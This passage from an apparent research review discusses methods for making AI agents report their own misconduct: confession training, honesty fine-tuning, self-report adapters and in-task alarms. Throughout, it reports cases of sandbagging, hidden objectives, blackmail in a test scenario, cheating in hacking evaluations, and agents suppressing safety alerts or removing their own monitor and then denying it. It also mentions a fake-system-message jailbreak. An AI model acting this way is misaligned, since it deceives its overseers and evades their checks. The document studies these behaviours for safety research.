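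Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In the version that MIT Technology Review described, the model had to answer ten simple arithmetic questions after reading that a score above 50% would get it wiped and retrained. It reasoned that it should stay below the threshold, answered five questions correctly and got the other five wrong on purpose. In its confession, the model admitted that the wrong answers were intentional.

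After the newer training, more of the confessions about sandbagging fell short. The researchers read them and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. How serious this is depends on what counts as the misconduct. Wu has said that the original evaluation checked only whether the confession showed that the model had answered incorrectly. By that standard, many of the borderline confessions would presumably pass.

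Another commenter found the regression more worrying than the post suggested. In most tests, a missing explanation could be due to confusion. With sandbagging, researchers can check the motive independently by removing the threat from the prompt and seeing whether the wrong answers disappear. The commenter worried that confession training might make models more open about gaming tests but less open about other misconduct. Developers have a commercial reason to notice gaming, since it spoils their training, and less reason to notice other misconduct.

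Barak agreed that it needed investigation. He said that confessions currently work better for finding out what a model did than why it did it, and that a model may not know all the influences on its own answer. For many purposes, knowing what the model did is enough. A user who learns that half the answers are wrong knows not to rely on them, whatever the motive. But a developer checking whether a model is hiding its abilities also needs to know the motive.

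### Confessions compared with reading the model's reasoning

Barak and colleagues see confessions as complementary to reading a model's written reasoning. Training rewards confessions for honesty, whereas the only pressure on reasoning is to be useful for the task. Reasoning can therefore reveal problems nobody thought to look for. A confession follows a fixed form, so a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out something the form doesn't ask about.

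Confessions have the advantage that they may not depend on readable reasoning. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning. The model that confesses also gave the answer, so it can draw on its internal states from the original work, including anything it never put into words. An outside monitor that reads the reasoning can't access those states. Whether this access makes confessions more accurate is an open question. The researchers hoped to test it by having a model confess on behalf of a different model and comparing the accuracy with that of its own confessions.

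Barak and colleagues ran one preliminary comparison, using datasets that OpenAI had built to test monitors of written reasoning. A monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions improved the result on some datasets. The datasets suited the method poorly, because many of them test whether a hint or a bias influenced the model's answer, which a list of unmet requirements wouldn't naturally mention. They thought gaming would be a fairer subject, but their post doesn't report a comparison on it.

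### Whether the training made the model more honest

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran the study by Wang and colleagues, distinguished between two ways self-report training might help. It might correct a model that would otherwise lie, or create a channel in which the model is honest even though it still lies elsewhere. Anthropic's own attempt at such a channel had not clearly worked. Marks still thought the idea was promising, but doubted that the OpenAI experiments had demonstrated either effect.

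Marks noted that GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before any confession training, as Barak acknowledged. The ordinary training tasks didn't reward dishonest confessions, so there was probably little lying for the new training to remove. The researchers' error analysis found no case in which the trained model had left out its misconduct on purpose. Marks asked for the same analysis of the model before confession training, and Wu reported that it found none there either. If neither version omitted things deliberately, fewer deliberate omissions are unlikely to explain the improvement. Marks concluded that the trained model was probably just more thorough and competent at writing confessions, which he considered useful but different from being more honest.

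Marks had also suspected at first that the model had merely learned the preferences of its training judge. Wu replied convincingly that the training judge had a general instruction to score the report's accuracy, while the test judge had a specific question, such as whether the report suggests that the model answered problems incorrectly. The tests were also unlike the training tasks. Marks withdrew this explanation and rewrote part of his critique.

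Wu conceded that something similar could be happening. The training judge seemed to score longer confessions higher. A longer confession contains more sentences that a test judge might count as an admission, so confession rates could rise without the model becoming more honest. False alarms should then rise too, and they did rise slightly on some tests.

Wu's main counterargument was the word-count experiment, in which nobody had trained the model to be dishonest. The model picked up its trick from a weak grader, as models may in many ordinary training tasks, and its confessions still became honest. One could reply that the model hadn't bothered to count, so its early confessions were not lies. Wu anticipated this and said that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest.

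That is a fair point for users, since careless and deliberate false reports do the same damage. But if training has taught the model to check its work, it should help most with careless mistakes, and it may not help at all with a later model that deliberately hides what it did.

OpenAI did not run the experiment of training the model against the weak grader without rewarding confessions and then requesting confessions anyway. Barak expected the confessions' accuracy to stay flat. Marks did not expect it to fall, and thought it might improve as the model learned to exploit the grader. He based this on his unpublished experiments, in which models that had learned to game coding tasks were asked to identify gaming. Barak said OpenAI would consider running the experiment but could not promise it, because it was technically awkward.

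The missing experiment would show how much confession training contributes, but not whether it makes the model more honest or makes it try harder, since an untrained model could confess badly for either reason. To separate the two, Marks wanted a test on a task where the model gives *dishonest* confessions without the training. Researchers would train it on confessions in unrelated tasks and check whether it then confessed honestly in this one. He also suggested asking for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question from the user. If the answers were equally good, the special channel would not be improving the confessions.

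Barak was less interested in training a model to lie in confessions and then training the lying away, though Marks explained that he had not meant that. Researchers may not need to train a model to lie first. When Transluce's testers confronted o3 about the prime number it had invented, it made up one excuse after another. A version of o3 with confession training would have been informative to study, and any newer model that defends false claims under questioning would also work.

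Marks's explanation fits the published tests better. The largest change after training was from being unsure about misconduct to stating it definitely, which is what greater thoroughness would produce. The word-count result fits either explanation, and the control that could separate them has not been run.

### A small reproduction

An independent researcher has since repeated the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, which had to write five sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. A smaller, weaker model, Qwen3-4B, graded the answers. A simple program judged the confessions by counting the words and rewarding the model for reporting the result correctly, which made it a better judge than the one OpenAI used.

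The model would not learn to write false word counts by itself, so the prompt told it to put a count after every sentence. Even before training, it usually wrote the number the user had asked for, whatever the real length. Exact compliance stayed between 3% and 10% over 100 training steps, and the share of answers with false labels fell only from 95% to 81%. Over the same period, the confessions became more truthful and the weak grader accepted slightly more wrong answers. Each measurement used only 64 attempts, so small differences mean little.

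The reproduction also tested whether confessions hold up under pressure. Before the task, the model read one of several extra instructions:

| Extra instruction | Effect on the honesty of confessions |
|---|---|
| None | Improved with training |
| The model will have to answer twice, and both answers count | Improved with training, slightly higher than with no instruction |
| A reviewer likes confident answers that meet the requirements | Improved with training, slightly higher than with no instruction |
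| Failed answers are rejected and count against the model's score | Improved with training |
| Always claim full compliance, whatever the truth | Collapsed to about 3% |

The final instruction is an order to lie, so a small model's obedience is mostly evidence that it follows instructions. But it also means that this confession training did not make honest confessions take priority over everything else in the prompt. An operator could have made an agent hide its failures by telling it to.

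The result most relevant to the dispute between Marks and Wu came from models with no confession training. When the researcher asked them to number every word in their reasoning before confessing, most of the false confessions disappeared across several model sizes. Larger models also counted more often without being told to. On this task, then, models mostly gave false confessions because they had not checked their work.

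This supports the thoroughness explanation but provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, which the researcher was unable to produce. The researcher also tried competitive programming, using a model taught to write the expected outputs directly into its code, but the model solved the easy problems properly and did not use the trick on the hard ones. The only way to make it cheat on purpose was to write the intention into its reasoning, which would also have scripted the confession.

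### Whether later models use confessions

OpenAI called its work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computing power and data, and planned to scale the method up. In the January 2026 discussion, Barak said that his team was studying the sandbagging result and similar questions, and that more study was needed "before actually deploying confessions".

Deployment would also raise a security problem. One commenter said they had won money in a competition for breaking AI models' safeguards by using a prompt that imitated a system message and asked for output with a field for restricted information. The commenter said the prompt had worked on more than 20 models and wondered whether confession training would make models more vulnerable to it. Barak agreed that a deployed model would have to learn to ignore fake requests for confessions and accept only those in a genuine system message.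 He added that a confession needs to say that the model withheld something and why, but generally doesn't need to include the withheld information.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has since applied the method at scale. The alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, doesn't mention confessions, and neither does OpenAI's shorter safety overview. Astra may still have had such training, since the card describes alignment work across the whole training process without naming every technique. But OpenAI would probably have mentioned confessions if they had played a large part in Astra's better results on honest reporting.

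The case for confessions has become stronger since January, when Barak and colleagues argued that they might outlast readable reasoning. Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra can also do many more kinds of task than earlier models without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only the model's actions to examine. OpenAI says in the system card that it is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activations and training that makes models easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things. Confessions would fit the second description. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without being caught, which makes the unexplained regression on sandbagging more important than it was in January.

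## Fine-tuning on examples of honest admission

In confession training, the model writes its own account and a judge rewards it for honesty. Developers can instead prepare examples of admissions and fine-tune the model to imitate them. This method needs no judge during training, and a few hundred examples can be enough.

Developers can only write true admissions about things people can check, such as a wrong answer to a school question. The falsehoods that matter most, such as a hidden goal or a step skipped in a long task, are hard to check, so examples of admitting them are hard to write. Researchers therefore train models on easily checked cases and test whether the habit of admission carries over to harder ones.

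### Admitting wrong answers to school questions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each training example is a short conversation in which the user asks one of the questions, the assistant answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Each question appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, making 770 examples.

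The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's messages, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it answered falsely 39% of the time and described its answer correctly 96% of the time.

They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a hidden objective. In one, an agent books flights for conference visitors while following a secret instruction to use only American Airlines, which costs far more. In another, it plans a day trip and secretly shares the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, an AI tutor tries to get the user's email address or pass on a suspicious link. The system message includes an instruction to keep the objective confidential. The tasks run for 20 to 150 turns, and the training data contains no mention of hidden objectives.

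After each task, the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one saying that it was pursuing a secret objective and the other that it was not. They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits) with precision (the share of its admissions that are true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before training, GPT-4.1 denied every hidden objective and scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98, and it falsely reported a hidden objective at most 1% of the time when it had none.

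The trained model also revealed some of the content of its objectives. The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. Depending on the task, they recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the trained model and none from the original. Giving the model an innocent cover story to offer made no difference in three of the four tasks.

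These results depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked whether the model's responses were harmful, F1 was only 0.32 for one wording and 0.55 for another, partly because booking overpriced flights isn't obviously harmful. The model also gave more denials when the researchers started with an open question such as "What is your secret objective?" than when they started with the two statements, so a user who asks casually might not get the same honesty.

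After the training, the model completed its hidden objectives and evaded an automatic monitor about as often as before. Its success rates on the objectives ranged from 45% to 100%, but it admitted having been given an objective whether or not it had achieved it. A user reading a final report mostly wants to know what the agent did, and this experiment doesn't measure whether the model reports that accurately.

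### Why the training included wrong answers

Li and colleagues trained a model both to give false answers and to admit to them. To see whether training on the false answers mattered, they trained another copy only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation. This copy detected hidden objectives much less reliably on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of them. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers closer to the model's own behaviour, restored part of the effect.

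This is probably because the original model had nothing to correct. It already judged such answers accurately about 99% of the time when asked. Training it only to give wrong answers, with no admissions, lowered its accuracy to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. Admission training therefore had dishonesty to correct only in the version that also learned to answer falsely. Sam Marks concluded from this result that, in general, training on admissions helps only in settings where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

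Another possible explanation is that the copy trained only on admissions kept its objective secret partly because it was still good at following orders. In the hidden-objective tests, an honest answer means disobeying the system message, and training on false answers also made the model less obedient. When a system message conflicted with the user's request, GPT-4.1 followed the system message 72% of the time before this training and 61% after it, and the researchers traced the drop to the false answers.

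Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause. An 11-point drop does look too small to explain how a model went from never admitting a hidden objective to nearly always admitting it. But they could not separate the two effects, and they recommend tests in which honesty does not require breaking an instruction.

The researchers also tested whether an admission has to match the truth or the model's beliefs for the training to improve honesty. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually giving the same wrong answer each time. They trained one copy of the model to call its usual answer false, which was correct, and another to call it true, which was wrong but matched what the model apparently believed. The first copy lost most of the improvement in honesty on the hidden-objective tasks, while the second kept much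 of it.

If someone builds a dataset of admissions from agents' work and labels sincere mistakes as lies, the agent learns to make admissions that it does not believe, and the training may fail to transfer. Random labelling errors matter too. Flipping 10% of the admissions in the original dataset, chosen at random, weakened the effect. The safest examples are probably overclaims that the agent's own tool results contradict, since the agent had the evidence.

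### Anthropic's comparison of methods

Wang and colleagues compared many ways of making a model more honest. No method could use labelled examples from the test settings. This rule suits the problem because a developer who could label those cases could check the model's claims directly.

The researchers define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead or is aware of the falsehood at the time. If a model generally knows the capital of France but writes "Toronto" because of some passing confusion, the answer counts as a lie. A false statement that the model believes is a sincere error, not a lie. They chose this definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could, in principle, catch using only the model itself.

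The researchers tested the methods in five settings. Two used the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three used models that they or their colleagues had fine-tuned to hide something.

| Setting | What the model does | Result with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Role pressure (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Lies when a role, such as campaign staffer, gives it a reason to | Close to 80% honest or better |
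| Harmful purpose (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Picks wrong answers when the user seems to want them for harm | Close to 80% honest or better |
| Secret instruction (fine-tuned) | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it | Close to 80% honest or better |
| Password (fine-tuned) | Does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password | Recovers 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
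| Hidden goal (fine-tuned) | Exploits invented biases in the models that grade it, and denies this | Least progress |

The training data came from about 10,000 system messages designed to make a model deceptive. One, for example, instructs an automotive assistant to play down serious faults. In half the examples, the user asks whether the assistant has any deceptive goals, and the assistant says that it does. In the other half, the assistant has already said something dishonest, such as telling a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal, and admits when asked that this was dishonest.

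Across the five settings, the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% after this training. A prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, did worse on average, as did adding random noise to those activations. The researchers also fine-tuned models on ordinary data, such as code and web text, to test whether any further training would make a model forget how to lie. This data helped much less than the honesty data, so the content of the examples mattered.

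The improvement is large, but the fine-tuned model with the extra prompt still lied in about a third of cases. In the hidden-goal setting, honesty fine-tuning alone reached only 36%, and prompting alone 10%. That setting is closest to what worries safety researchers most, where only the model knows the truth about itself.

Asking the original model four times with a good honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer more often than asking the fine-tuned model once, in every setting except the one with the secret instruction. This helps an auditor who can work out which of the four answers is right, but not a user who has only a single final report.

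### Using the model to detect its own lies

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies rather than prevent them. They showed a model a transcript of its own conversation and had it give a suspicion score for whether its answers contained false statements. Like Advani, they measured how often a lie gets a higher score than an honest answer (AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5).

The models already averaged 0.82 before honesty fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with the honest-only prompt raised the average to 0.88. The high baseline is surprising because three of the five models had learned to lie about the facts in question. Evidently, learning to state a falsehood did not teach them to defend it when they reviewed a transcript containing it. Showing the model a quoted transcript worked better than asking it in the same conversation whether it had just lied.

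Most of these detectors flagged about 5% of answers to everyday requests, and some of the flagged answers did contain errors. The researchers were unsure, but thought the detectors might be good enough to search a large store of past conversations for lies. They did not specifically try to build models that lie consistently. *Did you lie?* (2026) later evaluated lie detectors on models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. The next section returns to where such detectors fail.

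### The honest-only channel

Confession training has the model report honestly in a separate part of its output, where no other reward can encourage a lie. Wang and colleagues tried to create a similar separation by fine-tuning a model to answer honestly inside special tags when the user's message contained a marker, while leaving the ordinary assistant unchanged. They hoped that the tagged answers would keep the assistant's knowledge but not its tendency to lie.

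This did not clearly work. The models still sometimes lied in honest-only mode, about the same things the assistant lied about. Training honest-only mode to be honest also made the ordinary assistant more honest. The researchers tried to separate the two modes, in one version by training the assistant to lie in answer to the same questions, and in another by giving honest-only mode a strange, formal style full of text art. Neither version worked better than training the assistant to be honest and adding the honest-only prompt afterwards.

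*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) separates the two voices more sharply by training the honest one into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model does its task, so it cannot affect the answer. The developer then switches it on and asks the model to review its answer and end with "pass" or "fail".

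The researchers tested the adapter on an open copy of the hidden-goal model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Without the adapter, this model never admitted exploiting the biases. With it, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of those that did not. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, given the same answers, flagged only 46.1% of those that exploited a bias. The biases are fictional, so a model that has not learned about them has little basis for spotting them. The gap therefore suggests that the model with the adapter used knowledge it shared with the model under review. The adapter worked as well when the researchers left every topic related to gaming out of its training.

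Dietz and colleagues got a better result than Wang and colleagues, but on a task that was easier in one respect. They asked the model for a verdict on a particular answer, while Wang and colleagues asked it open questions about its goals. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the result for the best of two to four prompts.

Adapters do not always do this well. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives results for an earlier reporting adapter on seven hidden behaviours. The adapter's success ranged from almost perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and on how the model had acquired it.

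### Reporting misconduct as it happens

All these methods depend on somebody asking. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, instead trained agents to raise an alarm during the task by calling a tool named `report_scheming()`. The recipe has three steps:

1. Run the agent in 45 invented environments, with instructions to do a user's task and a hidden side task. After filtering, this gives about 400 pairs of contrasting trajectories for each model.
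2. Have a labeller who knows the hidden task find every tool call that served it, and insert a call to `report_scheming()` beside each one.
3. Fine-tune the agent on the edited trajectories.

The training teaches the agent a narrow habit of admitting covert misconduct when it commits it, without trying to change the agent's goals or make it honest in general. The researchers reasoned that language models have difficulty suppressing a strongly learned continuation, which is also why it is hard to defend against prompts that get round a model's rules.

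The tests used 15 environments from existing benchmarks, covering coding, system administration and office work. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task undetected. Training reduced this from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. Agents almost never raised an alarm in harmless runs.

A separate copy of GPT-4.1 that monitored the agent's actions did worse, missing 38% to 46% of the successful hidden tasks that self-reports detected, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 5% of harmless runs. Self-reports did better when each step looked harmless, as when an agent booked expensive flights one at a time. The monitor did as well or better when a single action revealed the hidden task, such as downloading malware. Self-reporting worked less well when the researchers wrote prompts to defeat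 it, and combining it with the monitor was more robust than using either alone.

As in the study by Li and colleagues, the training did not reduce the misconduct itself. The researchers count this as an advantage, because training agents to behave better had worse side effects. Training agents to ignore hidden instructions also cut their compliance with harmless ones from 97% to 4%.

The agent had been instructed to do the hidden tasks, but an agent might also misbehave on its own initiative. The researchers therefore put the agent in charge of a company inbox, where it learned that an executive wanted to replace it. It could blackmail him or leak confidential information, though nobody had told it to do either. The self-reporting habit carried over to this case, and more strongly the more training pairs the agent had seen.

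It is less clear whether the habit would help with ordinary misreports. In training, the agent always had a hidden task, and the labels marked the steps that served it. An agent that opens 11 of 80 files and reports all 80 as done has no hidden task, and there may be no single step it would recognise as misconduct. Lee and colleagues did not test unfinished work of this kind.

### Stating a shortcut in the reasoning

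In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that learns to mention its shortcuts before reinforcement learning will keep mentioning them once training rewards the shortcuts.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue might be a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option A, or a piece of leaked data containing an answer. If the model follows the cue without mentioning it in its written reasoning, anyone reading that reasoning will be misled.

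To build the training data, the researchers found questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer without the model mentioning it. They took the reasoning the model had written without the cue and had another model edit it lightly to acknowledge the cue and give the cued answer. They fine-tuned Llama on examples with two kinds of cue and kept five other kinds for testing.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a deliberately faulty grader. On 90% of the questions, it rewarded the wrong answer that the cue pointed to, and on the rest it rewarded the right answer. Every version of the model learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time. The researchers then measured the share of all answers that were silent shortcuts:

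silent shortcuts = (1 − share of shortcuts mentioned) × share of answers that follow the cue

They compared this training with no preparation and with consistency training, which teaches the model to ignore cues. The table gives averages for the five kinds of cue that neither method had covered.

| Preparation | Shortcuts mentioned, before reinforcement learning | Shortcuts mentioned, after | Silent shortcuts, before | Silent shortcuts, after |
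|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Training to mention cues | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Teaching the model to ignore cues looked like the best method before reinforcement learning but was the worst afterwards, so a developer who measured only the first stage would have picked the wrong one. Reinforcement learning with the faulty grader brought the shortcuts back, and the model had lost its already weak habit of mentioning them.

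The share of shortcuts that the trained model mentioned more than doubled during reinforcement learning, although the grader gave no credit for mentioning them. According to the researchers, a model that already mentions cues learns the shortcut most easily by reasoning openly about it, so rewarding the answer also strengthens the admission.

However, the quality of the admissions fell. Early ones often said which answer the model would otherwise have chosen, while later ones tended to mention only that there was a cue. The model also began to make similar admissions on some questions that had no cue. Near the end of training, it mentioned a cue almost every time, which was accurate here only because it was following the cue almost every time. The researchers also warn that teaching a model to discuss shortcuts could lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

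The admissions appear in the model's reasoning, which users of a finished product may never see. A developer monitoring training could use them to find and repair a faulty grader. Turpin and colleagues advise against penalising the admissions, because other researchers have found that doing so teaches models to hide their intentions.

### Training where the model would otherwise be dishonest

Marks's rule fits how the successful studies built their data. Lee and colleagues started from agents that were covertly pursuing a side task, and Turpin and colleagues rewrote cases in which the model had concealed a cue. Wang and colleagues used system messages that made a model deceptive. Li and colleagues had to create the dishonesty themselves, and when they left it out, most of the benefit disappeared.

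In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that had not been made dishonest for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or falsify subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer truthfully, which shows that they know the facts. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the kind of data that Wang and colleagues used, which included nothing about the censored subjects. Over ten attempts per question, the share of relevant facts that the smaller model revealed rose from 26% to 73%.

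Ordinary chat examples that didn't target dishonesty also made the models more truthful, perhaps because the training weakened the censorship. Honesty examples worked better, but no method removed every falsehood. Training on unrelated honest data can therefore help when the dishonesty comes from a small amount of recent training, but this gives little reason to expect it to help with a habit learned over a long run of reinforcement learning.

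For agents, the rule implies that examples of honest reports on short, easy tasks will achieve little, because many agents already report those accurately. Developers would need examples from the tasks on which their own agents mislead people, such as long file reviews, with the false claims replaced by admissions.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction of this kind will be enough, because models are under pressure to appear finished throughout their later training. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model had learned misaligned behaviour from gaming, standard safety training removed it in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones. The results of Li and colleagues are more encouraging, since lessons from two-turn conversations carried over to tasks of up to 150 turns. But among these studies, only Turpin and colleagues then trained their model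 with a faulty grader, and that grader scored only the final answer, so admitting the shortcut did not lower the model's score. A grader that gives higher scores for good news in the final report would work against the fine-tuning.

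## Why a trained self-report can still be wrong

A grader that rewards good news can undo honesty training, but reports can also be wrong when the training has worked. To disclose a failure or a shortcut, an agent has to notice it, consider it worth reporting and then mention it. The recall of its reports, meaning the share of actual failures and shortcuts that they disclose, is therefore

recall = share noticed × share of those considered worth reporting × share of those mentioned

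If an agent notices 60% of its failures and shortcuts, considers 80% of those worth reporting, and mentions 90% of what remains, it reports 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43%, of the total. The training methods described so far mostly raise the 90% figure, and raising it to 100% would only bring the total reported to 48%. These figures are hypothetical, but there is evidence that agents miss some failures and shortcuts at each step.

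### Failures the agent does not notice

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each model tried each task five times. Submitting a patch amounts to a claim that the bug is fixed, which the project's own tests then check.

| Model | Runs in which it submitted a patch | Runs in which the patch passed the tests | Tasks (of 50) with five patches submitted and none passing |
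|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, and more than half of those patches failed. The 19 tasks it got wrong every time account for 68% of its failed runs.

Mehta didn't examine what the agents wrote about their work, so the study doesn't show what they believed. But many of the failures look like misreadings of the task. In one task, Astropy, an astronomy library, was silently converting a certain kind of data, and the fix was to delete the conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five runs. A model's failed patches for the same task also resembled each other much more than patches for different tasks did. This comparison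 slightly overstates the evidence for misreading, since any two attempts at the same bug will probably edit the same code.

Some of the failures may have been marked wrongly. Eight tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. Mehta thinks the obvious reading of their bug reports leads away from the real fix, but the tests for those tasks may also reject reasonable patches. Mehta accepts that the tests are an imperfect standard.

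Honesty training does little to correct the self-reports of an agent that has misread its task. The training rewards the agent for stating what it believes, so an agent that wrongly believes it has fixed a bug is rewarded for saying so. Running the agent several times and comparing the results doesn't help much either, because the runs tend to produce the same wrong fix.

Better self-checking can help by giving the agent new evidence before it writes its report. In the small reproduction of OpenAI's word-count experiment, most false confessions disappeared when the models had to number every word first. Checking a bug fix is harder, because an agent that has misunderstood the bug will probably check for the wrong thing. Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing any code. The share of patches that passed barely changed (44.4% without the instruction, 44.0% with it), although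 the number of tasks on which all five patches failed fell from 19 to 16. Asking the model to state its understanding of the bug first didn't help much either.

A useful check would have to rely on something other than the agent's own reading of the task, such as the project's existing tests or a second agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning. Mehta leaves self-verification to future work, so there is no direct evidence here that it would fix the problem.

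Honesty training still has some use in these cases. An agent may not know whether its patch works, but it knows whether it ran the project's tests. If it reports that it didn't, the user has a reason to run them.

Agents also often fail to notice when there is nothing to do. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in ten of the tasks before the agent started, but still gave it the original bug report. Depending on the model, agents edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Such an agent would presumably report, sincerely, that it had fixed the bug.

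### Shortcuts the agent considers allowed

An agent can know exactly what it did and still leave it out of a report because it sees nothing wrong with it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes signs of this in hacking tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. In each test, a model has to find a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. Rules limit which systems it may attack and which methods it may use. AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks these rules to reach the goal by a route that the test should not permit.

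AISI had a monitoring model read the full trajectories of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. AISI accidentally made one test impossible to solve, and the model working on it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. NDTV reports that the OpenAI models were more likely to cheat than the Anthropic ones.

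AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model admitted an action that met AISI's definition, it often said the action was allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

A trained self-report can still be wrong partly because of how the question is worded. To answer "Did you break any rules?", the agent has to recall what it did and also judge whether the rules forbade it. An agent that searched the internet for a solution, and thinks it was allowed to, will sincerely answer no. If the question is "Which outside websites did you contact, and what for?", the person asking makes that judgement, so the agent doesn't need to agree with the developer about what counts as cheating.

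Training agents to call such actions wrong would also be a risky fix. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on admissions it apparently didn't believe lost most of the improvement in honesty on other tasks. It seems better to teach the agent what the rules forbid before training it to admit breaking them.

Misunderstanding can't explain every case, though. AISI saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. According to the news site Forkast, AISI also found that in its summaries to users, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out strategies it had called cheating in its reasoning. If this second-hand account is right, the model had classified those actions the way AISI would and still didn't report them fully.

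### Questions that miss the fault

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which an agent truthfully reported following an instruction but left out something more serious. A researcher asked the agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, to build evaluation tasks from staff feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything in Slack while it searched. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, but later took it as a reason to suppress them, even though its subagent had warned against doing so. It then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

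This was an omission. If the researcher had asked whether the agent had followed the rule about Slack, an honest answer would have been yes.

A fixed form such as OpenAI's confession format has the same weakness, because this agent could truthfully have marked the Slack rule as met. The format's question about difficult judgement calls might have led the agent to report the suppressed alerts, since it had changed its mind about them during the task. But nobody has published a test of confessions on a case like this.

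Some agents seem to hold back information until someone asks for it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes one from an earlier set of OpenAI disclosures. After failing to find some historical data, the agent proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. A direct question might have gotten an honest answer, but the user would have had no particular reason to ask.

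The wording of the question matters even after honesty training, as it did for the model that Li and colleagues trained. A developer can't write a question for every possible fault. Broad questions about actions, such as "What did you change or switch off that the task didn't require?", probably cover more faults. But they would also produce longer answers and more false alarms, and they still depend on the agent recognising that an action belongs in the answer.

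### Denials

The other case in OpenAI's October disclosure is harder to explain, because someone did ask the right question. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates it to three days after the Slack case. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own safety monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not removed it.

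According to Help Net Security, one agent had told another never to disable the monitor. The second agent passed the work to a subagent with a looser version of that rule, and both then read the looser version as permission to remove the monitor. The final report said the work was done but didn't mention the removal. When the user asked directly, the second agent denied the removal.

The agent probably noticed the removal, because it had considered whether the monitor should stay on. It may have thought the removal was allowed, but that would explain the omission better than the denial. It may have lied, or it may have carelessly given a quick, reassuring answer without checking what the subagent's changes had done. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is trying to find out whether the models don't understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it.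 Its plans include rerunning the agents from the same point in the task and examining their internal activations. The reruns should at least show whether the denial was a rare accident or the model's usual behavior in that position.

Astra also has OpenAI's best results on honest reporting. One denial doesn't contradict those results, because a model that rarely makes false reports will still make some if enough people use it. But the low rates aren't very reassuring if the remaining false reports are about the agent's own oversight. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, though it isn't clear from the news accounts whether those agents denied it.

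### Faults hidden before the final report

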